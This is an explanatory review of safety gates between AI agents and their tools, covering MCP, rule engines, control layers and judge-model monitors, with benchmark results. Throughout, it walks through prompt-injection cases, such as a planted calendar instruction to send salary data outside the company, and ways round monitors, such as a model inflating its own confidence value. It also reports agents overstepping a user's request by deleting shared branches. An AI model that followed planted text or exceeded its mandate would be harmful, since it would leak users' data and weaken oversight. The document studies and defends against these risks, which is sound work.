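# Where to place safety checks between AI agents and their tools in organisations

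## How an agent's proposed action becomes a real one

A language model on its own only produces text. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes how, without tools, the model suggests steps and a person carries them out one at a time. An AI agent combines a language model with software that carries out the steps, so the model's output can change something outside the conversation, such as a calendar, database, bank balance or inbox. Organisations now give agents access to mail, payments and personnel records, and some run several agents that pass work to one another.

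*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a narrative review of 89 sources, cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that appeared in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026. The review defines a tool call broadly, and usefully, as any request by a model that makes a system outside the model read, write, send, compute or otherwise act. Reading counts because what an agent reads can shape what it does next.

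### One tool call from start to finish

Those 177,436 tools all use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting models to outside systems. The July 2026 revision, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), describes an exchange between a model, a client (the software around the model) and a server (the software that offers the tools). Suppose an employee asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings.

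1. The client asks the server what tools it has. The server returns a list that gives each tool's name, a description in ordinary language, and a schema, which is a formal statement of the arguments the tool accepts.
2. The client puts those descriptions into the model's context, the body of text the model works from, alongside the employee's request.
3. The model picks a tool and emits a structured call. Here that is the name of the calendar-reading tool plus the dates of the week. Nothing outside the model has changed yet.
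4. The client sends the call to the server, which runs it and returns a result.
5. The client adds the result to the context. The model now has the titles, the times and the text of every invitation, and it either emits another call or writes the summary.

The model proposes a tool call, and ordinary software carries it out. A gate is a check between these two steps that can stop the call, change it, or send it to a person for a decision. Security engineers call this a policy enforcement point.

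The Model Context Protocol leaves most of the gating to whoever builds the client and the server. Its specification requires servers to validate inputs and apply access controls. It only recommends that a human always be able to deny a call and that the client show the user the arguments before sending them, so a product can conform with no human check at all. It also recommends that clients pass a tool's error messages back to the model so that it can correct itself and retry. This is sensible for a badly formatted date but riskier when the error is a gate's refusal, because the model may try again with different arguments.

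Tool descriptions also deserve some suspicion, because whoever runs the server writes them. A server can attach hints to a tool, such as a flag that marks it as read-only. But a server can claim a tool is read-only and delete the user's files anyway, as a March 2026 post on the project's blog warned (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Clients must therefore treat such hints as untrusted unless they trust the server.

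Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write the loop in one line:

a_t ~ f( · | p, Tr_{t−1}, M_t)

At step t, the model f samples an action a_t, given the user's prompt p, the record Tr of earlier actions and their results, and the agent's stored memory M. The text of an invitation, for example, enters through Tr as the result of a calendar call. To decide whether the action is legitimate, Siu and colleagues also consider the state of the outside systems, the set of sources that the system has authenticated, and a graph of which source may access what. The model samples its action without these three inputs, and a gate that received only the model's inputs would lack them too.

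### What a second agent changes

In many deployments, an orchestrator agent plans the work and hands parts of it to sub-agents. Each agent runs the same loop, but adding agents creates more ways into it.

A single agent takes instructions from the user and the organisation that set it up, but a sub-agent takes them from another model, the orchestrator, which may have drawn on anything it had read when writing them. The sub-agent's answer then goes back into the orchestrator's context, so text of unclear origin can travel in both directions.

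Surapani and colleagues describe how context is lost at each hop. The orchestrator condenses the user's task and gives the sub-agent a partial description. The sub-agent then calls a tool with a credential that identifies the software it runs on but not the user. The service that receives the call can confirm that the caller is genuine, but it has no record of what the user asked for.

Agents can have several routes to the same effect. Suppose an orchestrator and two sub-agents can each call the company's email tool, and one sub-agent can also run code that contacts the mail server directly. There are then four ways to send an email. A gate on the orchestrator's own calls covers only one of them. The route through the gate is called the mediated path, and calls by the other three routes go unchecked, however good the gate is.

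### Who is involved, and two questions about them

Security engineering has an old word for the parties in such a system. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a tutorial from 1975, define a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorisations, and so as the unit of accountability. Surapani and colleagues count five kinds in an agent system:

- the user, whose request starts the work and who is the source of legitimate authority over it;
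- the deploying organisation, which chooses the models and tools, sets policy and issues credentials;
- the orchestrator;
- the sub-agents;
- the tools, meaning the mailboxes, databases and payment services where a call finally takes effect.

The user and the organisation limit each other. A user can ask for something that company policy forbids, and a company can install a tool that some users have no right to use. The two kinds of agent are on the list because they hold and pass on authority, but that does not make them good judges of it. Surapani and colleagues assume that language models are unreliable on authorisation, but not that they are malicious.

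Accountability for agents' actions currently seems poor. The review by Surapani and colleagues cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata, which found that only 28% of organisations could trace their agents' actions to a responsible human across all their environments, though they rightly caution that the survey may not be representative.

Much confusion about agent security comes from treating authority and provenance as one question when they need separate answers. Authority concerns who passed permission to whom, and for what. The permission that reaches an agent is its delegated scope, defined by the actions, objects, amounts and time it covers. Whether that scope shrinks as agents pass it along, a property called attenuation, is a separate dispute. Provenance concerns where a piece of content came from. Surapani and colleagues draw authority and provenance as two graphs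 over the same system, with tools appearing in both. For example, an agent needs permission to read a mailbox, where strangers can also leave text.

Checking only where a call's text came from, or only whether the assistant may make the call, can lead to a bad decision. Suppose an employee who is running late for a meeting tells the assistant to let the organiser know. The assistant takes the organiser's address from the invitation, which an outsider wrote. The email is entirely proper, but a gate that blocked every call containing outside text would stop it. A gate that checked only whether the assistant may send email would allow it, but would also allow an email sent because of instructions in the invitation.

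### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

That second message is the running example, and its set-up comes from Surapani and colleagues. The employee asks the calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings. One invitation contains an instruction to send her salary information to an address outside the company. To comply, the assistant would have to make two calls she didn't ask for, one to the personnel system and one to email.

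The case is hypothetical, but researchers have demonstrated its entry point. *Model Context Protocol* describes how they planted instructions in the description of a Google Calendar event and combined a calendar server with a tool that runs code on the user's machine.

This is prompt injection, in which a model treats text in a document, message or tool result as an instruction. It works because the user's request and the planted text arrive in the same context. The MCP project says models cannot reliably tell the two apart, so an attacker who can keep trying may succeed even if most attempts fail. This is easier to defend than Surapani and colleagues' claim that the model gives all of that text equal authority. Their claim is too strong, since they also cite training methods that make models less likely to obey planted text.

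Some instructions in documents are legitimate, however. An employee might ask the assistant to work through the checklist in an invitation, for example. Siu and colleagues therefore criticise earlier definitions that count any prompt inside a piece of data as an injection. They say an indirect prompt injection, which arrives through outside content, occurs only when the agent follows instructions from an unauthorised source and the resulting action fails to serve the user's objective. They use "direct" injection for cases where an authorised user's prompt conflicts with higher-ranking instructions, such as the organisation's. The same request to delete the same file can be legitimate in one session and the result of an attack in another, depending on where the instruction came from and what the user wanted.

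This definition is better than the ones it replaces but harder to apply, because somebody has to work out which input caused the action. Siu and colleagues treat that step as an idealised function and accept that a perfect implementation may not exist.

The underlying fault is much older than language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells what he calls a nearly true story about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write files in its own system directory so that it could record usage statistics there. Users could also choose a file to receive debugging output, and one user chose the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the company's billing information.

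The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when written and became wrong when somebody later gave the compiler the licence. Hardy considers having the compiler inspect file names but finds no version that works. Banning writes to the whole directory would block people with a legitimate reason to write there, and banning writes to the billing file alone would leave the other sensitive files exposed. He concludes that the compiler held authority from both the user and the system and could not keep the two apart. It was a confused deputy, a component that somebody leads into using its own legitimate authority on behalf of a person who lacks it. Hardy's remedy is the capability, an unforgeable token that both names an object and carries permission to use it. With capabilities, the compiler could write debugging output only where the user was entitled to put it.

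The calendar assistant is in the same position as the compiler if it holds working credentials for the personnel system and for email. The author of the invitation has access to neither, but if the assistant follows the invitation's instructions, each service receives a valid request from a caller it recognises.

A second agent can make the problem even harder to see. Surapani and colleagues describe a case in which a user asks an orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains a payment request. The orchestrator passes that request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the task was read-only. The payment tool receives a valid credential and makes the payment. This can happen without any component's own logs showing a malfunction.

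The review concludes from this, rightly it seems, that the damage an injection can do depends far more on the authority the agent can use at that moment than on how clever the planted sentence is.

### Two principles from 1975

Saltzer and Schroeder list eight design principles for protecting information in the *Basic Principles of Information Protection* section of their tutorial. Writers on agent security repeatedly refer to two of them.

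Least privilege means that every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. For the calendar task, that would be read access to one week of one calendar, so the agent would lack the privileges to act on the planted sentence. But people want agents for jobs they have not fully specified in advance, so developers give the agents a broad set of tools at the start.

Restricting each tool separately is not enough either. Model Context Protocol borrows a rule of thumb from the programmer Simon Willison, who warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send messages out. Each is harmless enough alone, but the calendar assistant with personnel and email access has all three, and inspecting the email tool by itself would not reveal that.

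Complete mediation means that the system must check every access to every object for authority. This rules out the unguarded side routes that sub-agents create. It also makes remembered approvals suspect, since authority may have changed after the check. The Model Context Protocol specification applies this rule when a tool gives the model a reference to something stored, such as a shopping basket. The server should check the caller's authorisation each time the reference comes back.

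Saltzer and Schroeder also conclude that complete mediation requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. In 1975, that meant identifying which user or program was asking. Agents make this requirement harder to meet than the others, because a gate can identify exactly which program sent a call without being able to identify who wrote the text that prompted it.

### Where people disagree

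There are four main views in this field on which check to rely on most, though hardly anyone argues for using only one.

- Fixed, deterministic rules should decide each tool call, because a rule gives the same answer no matter how persuasive the text behind the call was.
- A judge model, a language model separate from the acting agent, should read each proposed call and return a verdict, because whether a call fits the task is often a question of meaning that no rule-writer anticipated.
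- The system's design should keep untrusted text away from the decisions about which tools to call, so that a planted instruction never gets to choose an action.
- The environment should allow so little, through narrow credentials, sandboxes and closed network routes, that even a call which slips past every other check can do only limited harm.

They differ on three questions. The first is where a check has enough information to evaluate a call and can still stop it. The second is whether authority actually shrinks as agents delegate to other agents. The third is whether an organisation's stacked checks fail independently or all miss the same calls.

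## The case for fixed rules at the tool call

A rule gate decides on a tool call by applying fixed rules to the call and to trusted facts. In the calendar example, it compares the tool's name and arguments with conditions written before the invitation arrived, so it does not need to read the planted sentence. On this view, any decision that can make an organisation lose money or data should rest on code whose rules no text can change.

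Shi, He and colleagues (2025) explain in *Progent* why the tool call is a good place for fixed rules. Everything an agent does to the outside world goes through tool calls, and a call has a name and typed arguments, while the reasoning behind it is free text. A rule can therefore check from the call whether an email is going to an authorised recipient. Fixed rules also help after an accident, because an engineer can run the same call again, get the same verdict and correct the rule that produced it.

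### What goes into a rule gate and what comes out

Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *AGENTAO*, describe a runtime, the software an agent runs inside, whose gate is a function with four inputs:

D : T × A × Σ × P → {ALLOW, PROMPT, DENY}

T is the tool, A the arguments, Σ the current state of the session and P the policy. PROMPT means that a person decides. Each rule in the policy has a condition on the tool's name, one on the arguments and one on the state, plus the outcome to return when all three hold. Agentao applies its rules in this order:

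1. Deny the call if it is on a list of actions that are never acceptable.
2. Deny it if the session is read-only and the tool can change something.
3. Deny it if it matches a restriction set for this particular run.
4. Otherwise, return the outcome of the first matching rule set by the user or the host application.
5. If there is none, return the outcome of the first matching rule for the session's permission mode.
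6. If nothing has matched, ask a person when the tool carries a "requires confirmation" flag, and allow the call when it doesn't.

The order of the steps prevents a broad permission at step 4 from cancelling a restriction at step 3. Step 6 is more worrying, because a call to a known tool that no rule covers will go through unless somebody remembered to flag the tool. Jin and colleagues nevertheless call the procedure conservative and say that ambiguous cases fail closed, meaning the gate stops the call.

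Progent has the opposite default and blocks calls unless a rule allows them. It checks a tool's forbid rules first, then its allow rules, and a call passes only if no forbid rule matches and at least one allow rule does. This seems a much better default for an organisation that keeps adding tools, though it will annoy people more often.

Here is a short policy for an email tool, adapted from Progent's grammar. COMPANY_ADDRESS stands for a pattern that matches the company's own addresses.

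```
forbid send_email when not (to match COMPANY_ADDRESS); fallback: ask the user
allow  send_email when attachments.length == 0
block  every other send_email call
```

Suppose the employee is running late and asks the assistant to tell the organiser, a colleague. The assistant proposes an email to the colleague's company address with one line of text and no attachment. The forbid rule doesn't match, the allow rule does, and the email goes out.

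Now the assistant follows the planted instruction and proposes an email to an outside address with the employee's salary in the body. The forbid rule matches, so the gate holds the email and prompts the user. The allow rule would also match, because the email has no attachment, but the gate doesn't get to that rule. The gate makes both decisions without reading the invitation or the body of either email.

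When Progent blocks a call outright, its default error message invites the agent to try other tools or arguments and continue the task. Agentao's message tells the model not to retry the denied action by other means. Progent's wording probably lets agents complete more legitimate tasks, but it also encourages a hijacked agent to look for a gap in the rules.

Agentao also shows how a fixed rule can fail. In a customer-support workflow, the gate lets the agent send a reply only if its confidence is at least 0.9. The model supplies that confidence value as an argument of the call, so a customer's message that leads the model to report 0.95 can get a reply past the gate, even though the rule is deterministic. A sounder rule would use facts that don't come from the model, such as the type of ticket or the size of the refund. Jin and colleagues report no quantitative evaluation, so Agentao offers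 a design to learn from but no evidence about how well such gates work.

### Rules that change during a task

A single policy for every task has to allow any action that at least one task needs. If an assistant needs to send email for some tasks, the policy has to allow it even during tasks where the assistant shouldn't. Progent therefore has a language model write a policy for each task from the user's request, before the model has read anything from outside, and update it as the agent learns more.

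That puts a persuadable component back into the system, so Progent constrains it with an SMT solver, a program that can determine whether any values satisfy a set of logical conditions. The solver checks whether the current policy already allows every call that the proposed policy would allow. If it does, the update can only remove permissions, and Progent applies it automatically. If the update would allow even one new call, it needs approval.

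In an example from Shi, He and colleagues, a user asks an agent to work through a to-do list in an email. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent mail on Slack, a workplace messaging service, so the updater proposes adding tools for reading mail and posting messages, which requires approval. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the updater restricts messages to that name, and the restriction takes effect at once. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If the updater follows this instruction and proposes a rule that allows sending email, the solver flags the expansion and the approver can refuse it.

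The solver can establish that the agent is asking for more permission, but not whether it should get it. A legitimate to-do list and a malicious email both arrive as tool results, and whoever approves the extra permission has to tell them apart.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent with an approver that accepted every expansion, which they treat as the worst case. On AgentDojo, a standard benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defence and 1.0% with Progent. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it. GPT-4o, now an old model, served as both agent and policy writer.

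Without any updates, the initial policy reduced AgentDojo's figure to 2.5%. When a human reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, the figure fell to zero, and only 6% of updates needed approval. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. In a system with one coordinator and six specialist agents, a single Progent policy covered all the agents and stopped more than 95% of the attacks that had previously succeeded.

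An organisation can set fixed rules that take priority over the task policy. Progent evaluates the organisation's rules first, so no task policy can undo an explicit ban. However, an explicit permission also ends the check, so if the organisation's rules allow a tool outright, a narrower restriction in the task policy never applies.

### The Organizational Control Layer

Blocking a call protects the organisation but leaves the job undone. Shi, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Organizational Control Layer*, built a gate that also tries to repair bad actions, and tested it on price negotiation. It returns one of four outcomes and records each decision for audit:

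- Approve carries out the agent's proposal unchanged.
- Revise replaces it with a permitted version.
- Block carries out nothing.
- Escalate defers the action to a person, a trusted module or some other higher authority.

In the experiment, no person was involved. An "escalation" triggered a fixed procedure that rewrote the action, for example by moving a price to the nearest permitted value.

The design separates visible constraints, which the gate can observe when it decides, from hidden ones, which it can't observe and so can't enforce. The seller's minimum price is visible in this sense even though the buyer never sees it. A manager's spoken promise to hold back stock for another customer would be hidden.

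For the test, a language model wrote 50 adversarial buyer profiles based on patterns in real bargaining transcripts. Ten buyers invented personal crises to force the price down, ten tried to get the seller's bank details, ten attempted prompt injection, ten refused to specify what they wanted, and ten just wasted time. Each negotiated over an item with an opening price of $180, a seller's minimum of $90 and a buyer's maximum of $120.

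A seller agent running GPT-5.4 without the gate reached a deal in 94% of negotiations but carried out at least one unsafe action in 88% of them. It committed 205 violations in total. Only 12% of negotiations ended in a deal with no violation. With the gate, unsafe executions fell to 0% and deals with no violation rose to 96%. The average negotiation also took about half as many rounds.

A separate run compared six versions of the system to find out what produced the gain.

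| Version | Negotiations with an executed violation | Valid success |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 94% | 6% |
| Policy stated in the prompt | 98% | 2% |
| Check on the price floor only | 42% | 50% |
| Reference monitor that blocks violations | 0% | 62% |
| Control layer without replanning | 0% | 60% |
| Full control layer | 0% | 94% |

Telling the model the rules achieved nothing, which is good evidence that rules belong in code. Enforcing them before execution removed the violations, and replanning recovered the deals that blocking alone had lost, so Shi, Mo and colleagues credit the combination. They found a similar pattern when they compared the control layer with ToolGuard, which compiles written company policies into guard code. Neither system let a violation through, but the control layer reached valid deals in 100% of negotiations, while ToolGuard, which allowed one retry after a refusal,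 reached them in 60%.

The 0% is less impressive than it looks because the benchmark scores the gate by the same standard the gate enforces. A negotiation counts as unsafe when the agent executes an action that breaks the constraints, and the gate is designed to block such actions. The result confirms that the software applied its rules in 50 negotiations, but it can't reveal violations that neither the gate nor the scorer recognises. Shi, Mo and colleagues acknowledge that indirect phrasing might evade the checks. They also don't break the results down by buyer type, so the results don't show how well the gate handles prompt injection.

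The 96% is more informative, since a gate can easily be safe but useless. However, the average seller reward (profit above the floor minus a small penalty for each round) fell from 26.95 to 18.39. Shi, Mo and colleagues describe this as calibration, arguing that violations had inflated the baseline's reward. That may be part of the explanation, but they also report that the ungoverned agent does slightly better where the gap between the floor and the buyer's limit is narrow. The reward also fell with Gemini 3.1 but rose slightly with Qwen 3.5.

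Revision can also leak information. If the agent proposes $85 and the floor is $90, the gate changes the offer to $90. A buyer who keeps pushing and finds that the price always stops at $90 has probably learned the seller's minimum and can insist on it. Refusing the offer, or repeating the last permitted one, would give away less. The paper lists this risk as a limitation and includes no test with a buyer who tries to exploit it. Organisations should be wary of any gate that corrects an agent's proposals to a secret threshold.

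### Someone has to write the rules

The main objection to rule gates is that they depend on complete and correct rules. *Agenra* (2026), which presents a policy language with a formally verified core, notes that a monitor cannot enforce a requirement missing from its policy. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises the same objection to Progent, whose guarantees depend on policies that people tend to get wrong. It adds that malicious tool results may lead the updater to loosen the rules. The solver check addresses this second problem well, but only if somebody refuses bad expansions of what the rules allow.

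One response is to keep hostile text away from the model that writes the rules. In *ToolFence* (2026), an isolated model receives only the user's request and the tools' formal descriptions. It writes rules that limit how often a tool may run and where each argument may come from. A payment rule could require the recipient to come from a particular field of a particular record.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, divide the work between a model, a solver and a person. A language model drafts rules from tool specifications, examples of legitimate tasks and records of attacks. The rules operate on a finite set of facts about a call, such as whether the task permits outbound messages or whether an argument came from untrusted content. A solver called Z3 then looks for gaps and conflicts by searching for a combination of facts r and a verdict v that satisfies

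Domain(r) ∧ P(r, v) ∧ ¬A(r, v)

Here P is the drafted policy and A is a safety property, for example that nothing untrusted may cause data to leave the company. A solution is a counterexample, a situation in which the policy's verdict would break the property, and the model then revises the rules. When no counterexample remains for any property, administrators review the policy and freeze it before deployment. The solver can prove that the policy satisfies every listed property, but somebody still has to write the list, and the solver can't detect a missing property.

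On AgentDojo, no attack in the test set succeeded against ActGov with any of four models. On AgentDyn, a harder benchmark in which agents often have to take legitimate instructions from outside content, at most 0.7% of attacks succeeded. Attacks on undefended agents succeeded only 3% to 11% of the time in these tests, so the absolute improvement is modest. ActGov also prevented agents from completing some legitimate work. With DeepSeek-v4-pro on AgentDyn, the share of attack-free tasks completed fell from 77% to 60%.

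Progent did far worse there, at 22%. On AgentDojo with the same model, however, it beat ActGov by 82% to 76%. The comparison favours ActGov because Zhang and colleagues built its policies from half of the benchmark's attack cases, with human review, and gave the other systems no similar preparation.

Human review of the policies seems to matter. When Zhang and colleagues removed it and let models refine the policies alone, completion on AgentDyn fell to 53% with the best policy writer and to about 30% with the other two. They also used fewer rounds, less data and a different model than in the main test, so the drop can't all be attributed to the missing review. Attack success stayed below 1% throughout, so the automated policies erred towards refusing legitimate work.

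The agent did worse on unfamiliar work. A policy built for AgentDojo stopped every attack on AgentDyn, but the agent completed only 10% of its tasks. This is not very surprising, because only eight of the 19 rules in the published catalogue are active for both benchmarks. The others cover matters as specific as checking a bank balance after a payment. An organisation adopting this method should expect to redo much of the work whenever its agents take on a new kind of task.

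ActGov also relies on a model for some of its facts. One rule denies calendar actions whose content doesn't belong to the user's task, and a language model decides whether the content belongs. An attacker has less room to manipulate a model that chooses from a few fixed labels than one that gives a verdict, but the text the model reads can still influence its choice.

### Purpose, and harm that adds up

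Even a complete set of rules can't easily account for an agent's purpose. Under the email policy above, an agent can send the employee's salary to any colleague, because the address is inside the company and there is no attachment. If the meeting's organiser works elsewhere, the same policy holds up a harmless note about running late. More rules would help with these cases, but whether an email is proper often depends on why the agent is sending it, which a judge model could try to assess. Shi and colleagues accept that Progent can't stop attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as a seller's text that tricks a shopping agent into preferring one valid product over another.

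Calls that are harmless on their own can also add up to harm. An agent limited to $500 per payment can still make twenty payments of $499. Surapani and colleagues point out that agents combine tools across organisational and data boundaries. This makes the problem harder because the steps may not look alike.

In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. A planted note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a report file, which it then proposes to send to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, but the violation is in how the agent made the file several calls earlier.

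Their remedy is to track lineage. Whenever the agent writes a file, the monitor records everything that went into it. Before a file leaves, the gate checks that history against the user's restrictions, and it blocks the call if the history is incomplete. In tests on their own benchmark, the gate cut the rate at which one agent carried out unsafe effects from 43.3% to 5.0%, though the agent completed slightly fewer legitimate tasks. The policy has to be fairly subtle, because an acceptable file of totals also derives from the raw rows.

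Passing such cases to a person is not reliable. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny agents' proposed actions. Those who saw a conventional approval prompt approved 55% of the unsafe ones. The rate was 24% with an interface that stated the combined effect of the earlier steps, and 33% with a plain chronological log of the same facts, though the study was too small to confirm a difference between the interface and the log. A gate that asks the user for approval should therefore show what the whole sequence of calls will do.

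Accumulation within one kind of action is easier to handle, because a gate can keep a running total. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) limited how much a calendar agent could disclose in total. Without a guard, the agent exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs, although each call was permitted. With a guard that compared each call with the declared purpose, it still did so in 20 of 60. A guard that tracked the total and refused disclosures beyond the limit prevented every breach and blocked none of the harmless runs. A second model never exceeded the limit even without a guard, so how often this happens depends on the agent.

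*AGATE* (2026) applies the same idea to permissions in general. Each permission can have a limit per call, a total limit, an expiry date and a maximum number of uses. The gate deducts a call from the remaining allowance when it approves the call, before it knows whether the call worked. *Agenra* also counts failed attempts against the quota, which wastes some of it but prevents uncounted retries. But its proofs assume one call at a time, so they don't cover several sub-agents using the same quota at once.

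Counting fails when the harm is visible only by comparing runs. Pandey and colleagues describe a scheduling assistant that may reveal when an employee is free but not why she is busy. It offers one slot when her other appointment is an ordinary meeting and a different slot when it is a confidential interview. Each offer is acceptable on its own, but the choice of slot depends on the secret. They prove that a monitor that examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm cannot catch this kind of leak, whatever rules or model it uses. To detect such leaks, an organisation has to accept some false alarms or compare how the assistant behaves when only the private reason changes.

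## The case for a second model that judges each call

The email policy in the previous section took no account of what the employee had asked for. The argument for a judge model is that a check should be able to read her request, which she made in ordinary language, and compare each proposed call with it.

The problem arises even without an attacker. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two such incidents with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. One user asked it to "clean up old branches", which are lines of development in a code repository. The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the local copies. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have been somebody else's. A rule against deleting shared branches would have stopped the first deletion,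 but it would also stop an agent whose user had asked it to delete them.

*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests reviewers on this difficulty with 50 scenarios. Each scenario places one operation, such as a refund, in four contexts without changing its arguments. The written evidence authorises the operation in two contexts but not in the other two, for instance because somebody has revoked a delegation. A gate that checks only the call has to give the same answer in all four contexts, so it gets half of them wrong. Two of the eight reviewers tested, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS Safeguard, got all 160 test cases right. Nemotron allowed 58 of the 80 forbidden operations, and Qwen3Guard, which screens for harmful content, not authorisation, allowed 72.

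The same paper also contains good evidence for rules. Jing and colleagues encoded their experts' labels as formal policies over typed facts, and these policies reproduced 198 of the 200 labels. Rules were enough once somebody had extracted the facts from the text. The researchers also tested models on 1,215 requests from public examples for two policy engines. The facts in these requests were already structured, and the engines supplied the correct answers. Qwen3.5-27B agreed with the engines 99.1% of the time, while the smaller Qwen3.5-9B approved 261 of 448 forbidden requests. A judge model therefore seems most useful when the evidence is in prose. An organisation that already records who may approve what in a database should use a rule that checks the database.

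### What the judge receives and returns

Ge (2026), in *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems*, writes the check as a function:

Verify(a, T) = J(ρ(a, T)) ∈ {ALLOW, BLOCK}

Here a is the proposed tool call, T is the user's task, ρ is a template that turns a and T into a prompt, and J is the judge model. Under Ge's template, the judge must give a one-word verdict on whether the call is consistent with the task, followed by one sentence of explanation. In the calendar example, the judge would receive the request to summarise the week's meetings, along with a proposed email containing the employee's salary. It could conclude, without reading the invitation, that the email is unrelated to the summary.

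The main reason to use a separate model is that the acting agent has the invitation in its context. If the planted text led it to propose the email, it may well approve the email for the same reason. Ge found that OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, keeps its behavioural limits in a text file that the software adds to the agent's prompt, so the limits hold only if the agent follows them. The negotiation experiment in the previous section suggests that such limits have little effect, since putting the policy in the prompt did not reduce violations.

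A separate judge can still be misled if it receives the same text as the agent. Anthropic therefore gives its classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but removes the agent's prose and the results of its tools. This prevents the agent from winning approval by claiming that the user already agreed, and keeps instructions planted in tool results from reaching the classifier directly. When Anthropic put the prose and tool results back, the classifier got worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

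Removing this text makes some calls harder to judge. If the user never mentioned a job number, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found it in a query or made it up. The classifier would probably also struggle when an employee asks the assistant to work through the checklist in an invitation, because the checklist is a tool result.

The gate also has to be able to parse the judge's answer. Jing and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-9B for a structured review that listed the policy's requirements and the supporting evidence. In one run, the gate stopped all 80 forbidden operations, but only 22 of those stops were correct denials. In the other 58 cases, the model's answer was in the wrong format and the gate failed closed. Only 10 of the 80 legitimate operations went through. When the researchers forced the output into a fixed format, 71 legitimate operations went through, and the gate still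 stopped every forbidden one. Anyone who evaluates a judge should count unreadable answers separately from denials.

### The Layered Governance Architecture

Ge places the judge in a system of four layers:

1. A sandbox uses the operating system to isolate the agent's code from the rest of the machine.
2. An intent check asks a judge model whether each proposed call fits the task.
3. Inter-agent authorisation gives each agent a short-lived token that covers only its current subtask, and authenticates the data that agents pass to one another.
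4. An append-only audit log records every call, its arguments, its result and the agent that made it.

Most of the evidence concerns the intent check, which Ge tested on 1,081 tool calls. Of these, 504 were legitimate, 457 resulted from injected instructions or poisoned entries in a knowledge base, and 120 came from malicious plugins. GPT-4o-mini generated the calls in Chinese and then translated them into English. Ge alone checked the labels, using a sample of 108 calls.

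The table gives the results in Chinese, then English. The false alarm rates exclude the legitimate plugin calls, which Ge counted separately.

| Judge | Injected or poisoned calls stopped | False alarm rate | Malicious plugin calls stopped | Median delay (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 95.8% / 94.3% | 27.5% / 29.2% | 86.7% / 83.3% | 482 / 497 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.0% / 97.8% | 37.5% / 37.7% | 99.2% / 80.8% | 639 / 723 |
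| Qwen3.5-9B | 96.5% / 95.0% | 34.1% / 23.7% | 77.5% / 77.5% | 1,981 / 2,166 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 98.2% / 98.5% | 9.7% / 20.1% | 77.5% / 88.3% | 883 / 1,163 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 93.0% / 95.4% | 3.2% / 12.3% | 75.0% / 94.2% | 1,023 / 1,127 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, then GPT-4o-mini | 91.9% / 92.6% | 1.9% / 6.7% | not tested | 2,779 / 3,001 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, then Qwen2.5-14B | 95.6% / 94.7% | 6.0% / 9.7% | not tested | 2,658 / 2,979 |

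All five judges stopped between 93.0% and 98.5% of the injected and poisoned calls. Two older language classifiers, which estimate whether one sentence follows from another, stopped fewer than 10%. The judges' false alarm rates varied much more, and Llama-3.1-8B blocked more than a third of legitimate calls.

Malicious plugins were harder to catch. A plugin might summarise documents as requested while also sending data to an outside address disguised as a telemetry setting, so most of the call fits the task. Ge reports that the judges that balanced misses and false alarms reasonably well intercepted 75% to 94% of these calls. Llama's 99.2% interception rate on Chinese plugins means little because it also blocked 87.5% of the harmless ones. Machine translation may also have made the English attacks easier to spot. On 40 malicious plugin calls written directly in English, interception was 11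 to 17 percentage points lower.

The last two rows describe a cascade, in which the second judge re-examines only the calls the first blocked, and a call stays blocked only if both block it. In Chinese, adding GPT-4o-mini cut Qwen3.5-9B's false alarm rate from 34.1% to 1.9%, while interception fell from 96.5% to 91.9%. Requiring both judges to approve a call has the opposite effect. When Jing and colleagues put Safeguard behind Qwen3.5-27B this way, it removed the pair's one wrong approval but vetoed 171 legitimate requests. The benefit of a second judge also depends on whether the two make the same mistakes.

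Ge then sent 100 English calls through all four layers, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The system stopped 48 of the 50 malicious calls and 8 of the 50 legitimate ones. The median delay was about 980 milliseconds per call, and the three layers other than the judge added only about 18 of those. An agent that makes 40 calls in a row would wait about 39 seconds longer. The judge made every block, so the trial gave no evidence that the other layers would catch what the judge misses.

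Organisations can reduce the delay by shortening the second model's answers. When Ge capped Qwen3.5-9B's answers at 10 tokens (short pieces of text) instead of 50, the median delay on the Chinese calls fell from 1,981 to 303 milliseconds and interception barely changed. Much of the delay had come from writing the explanation, which helps whoever reviews the decision later.

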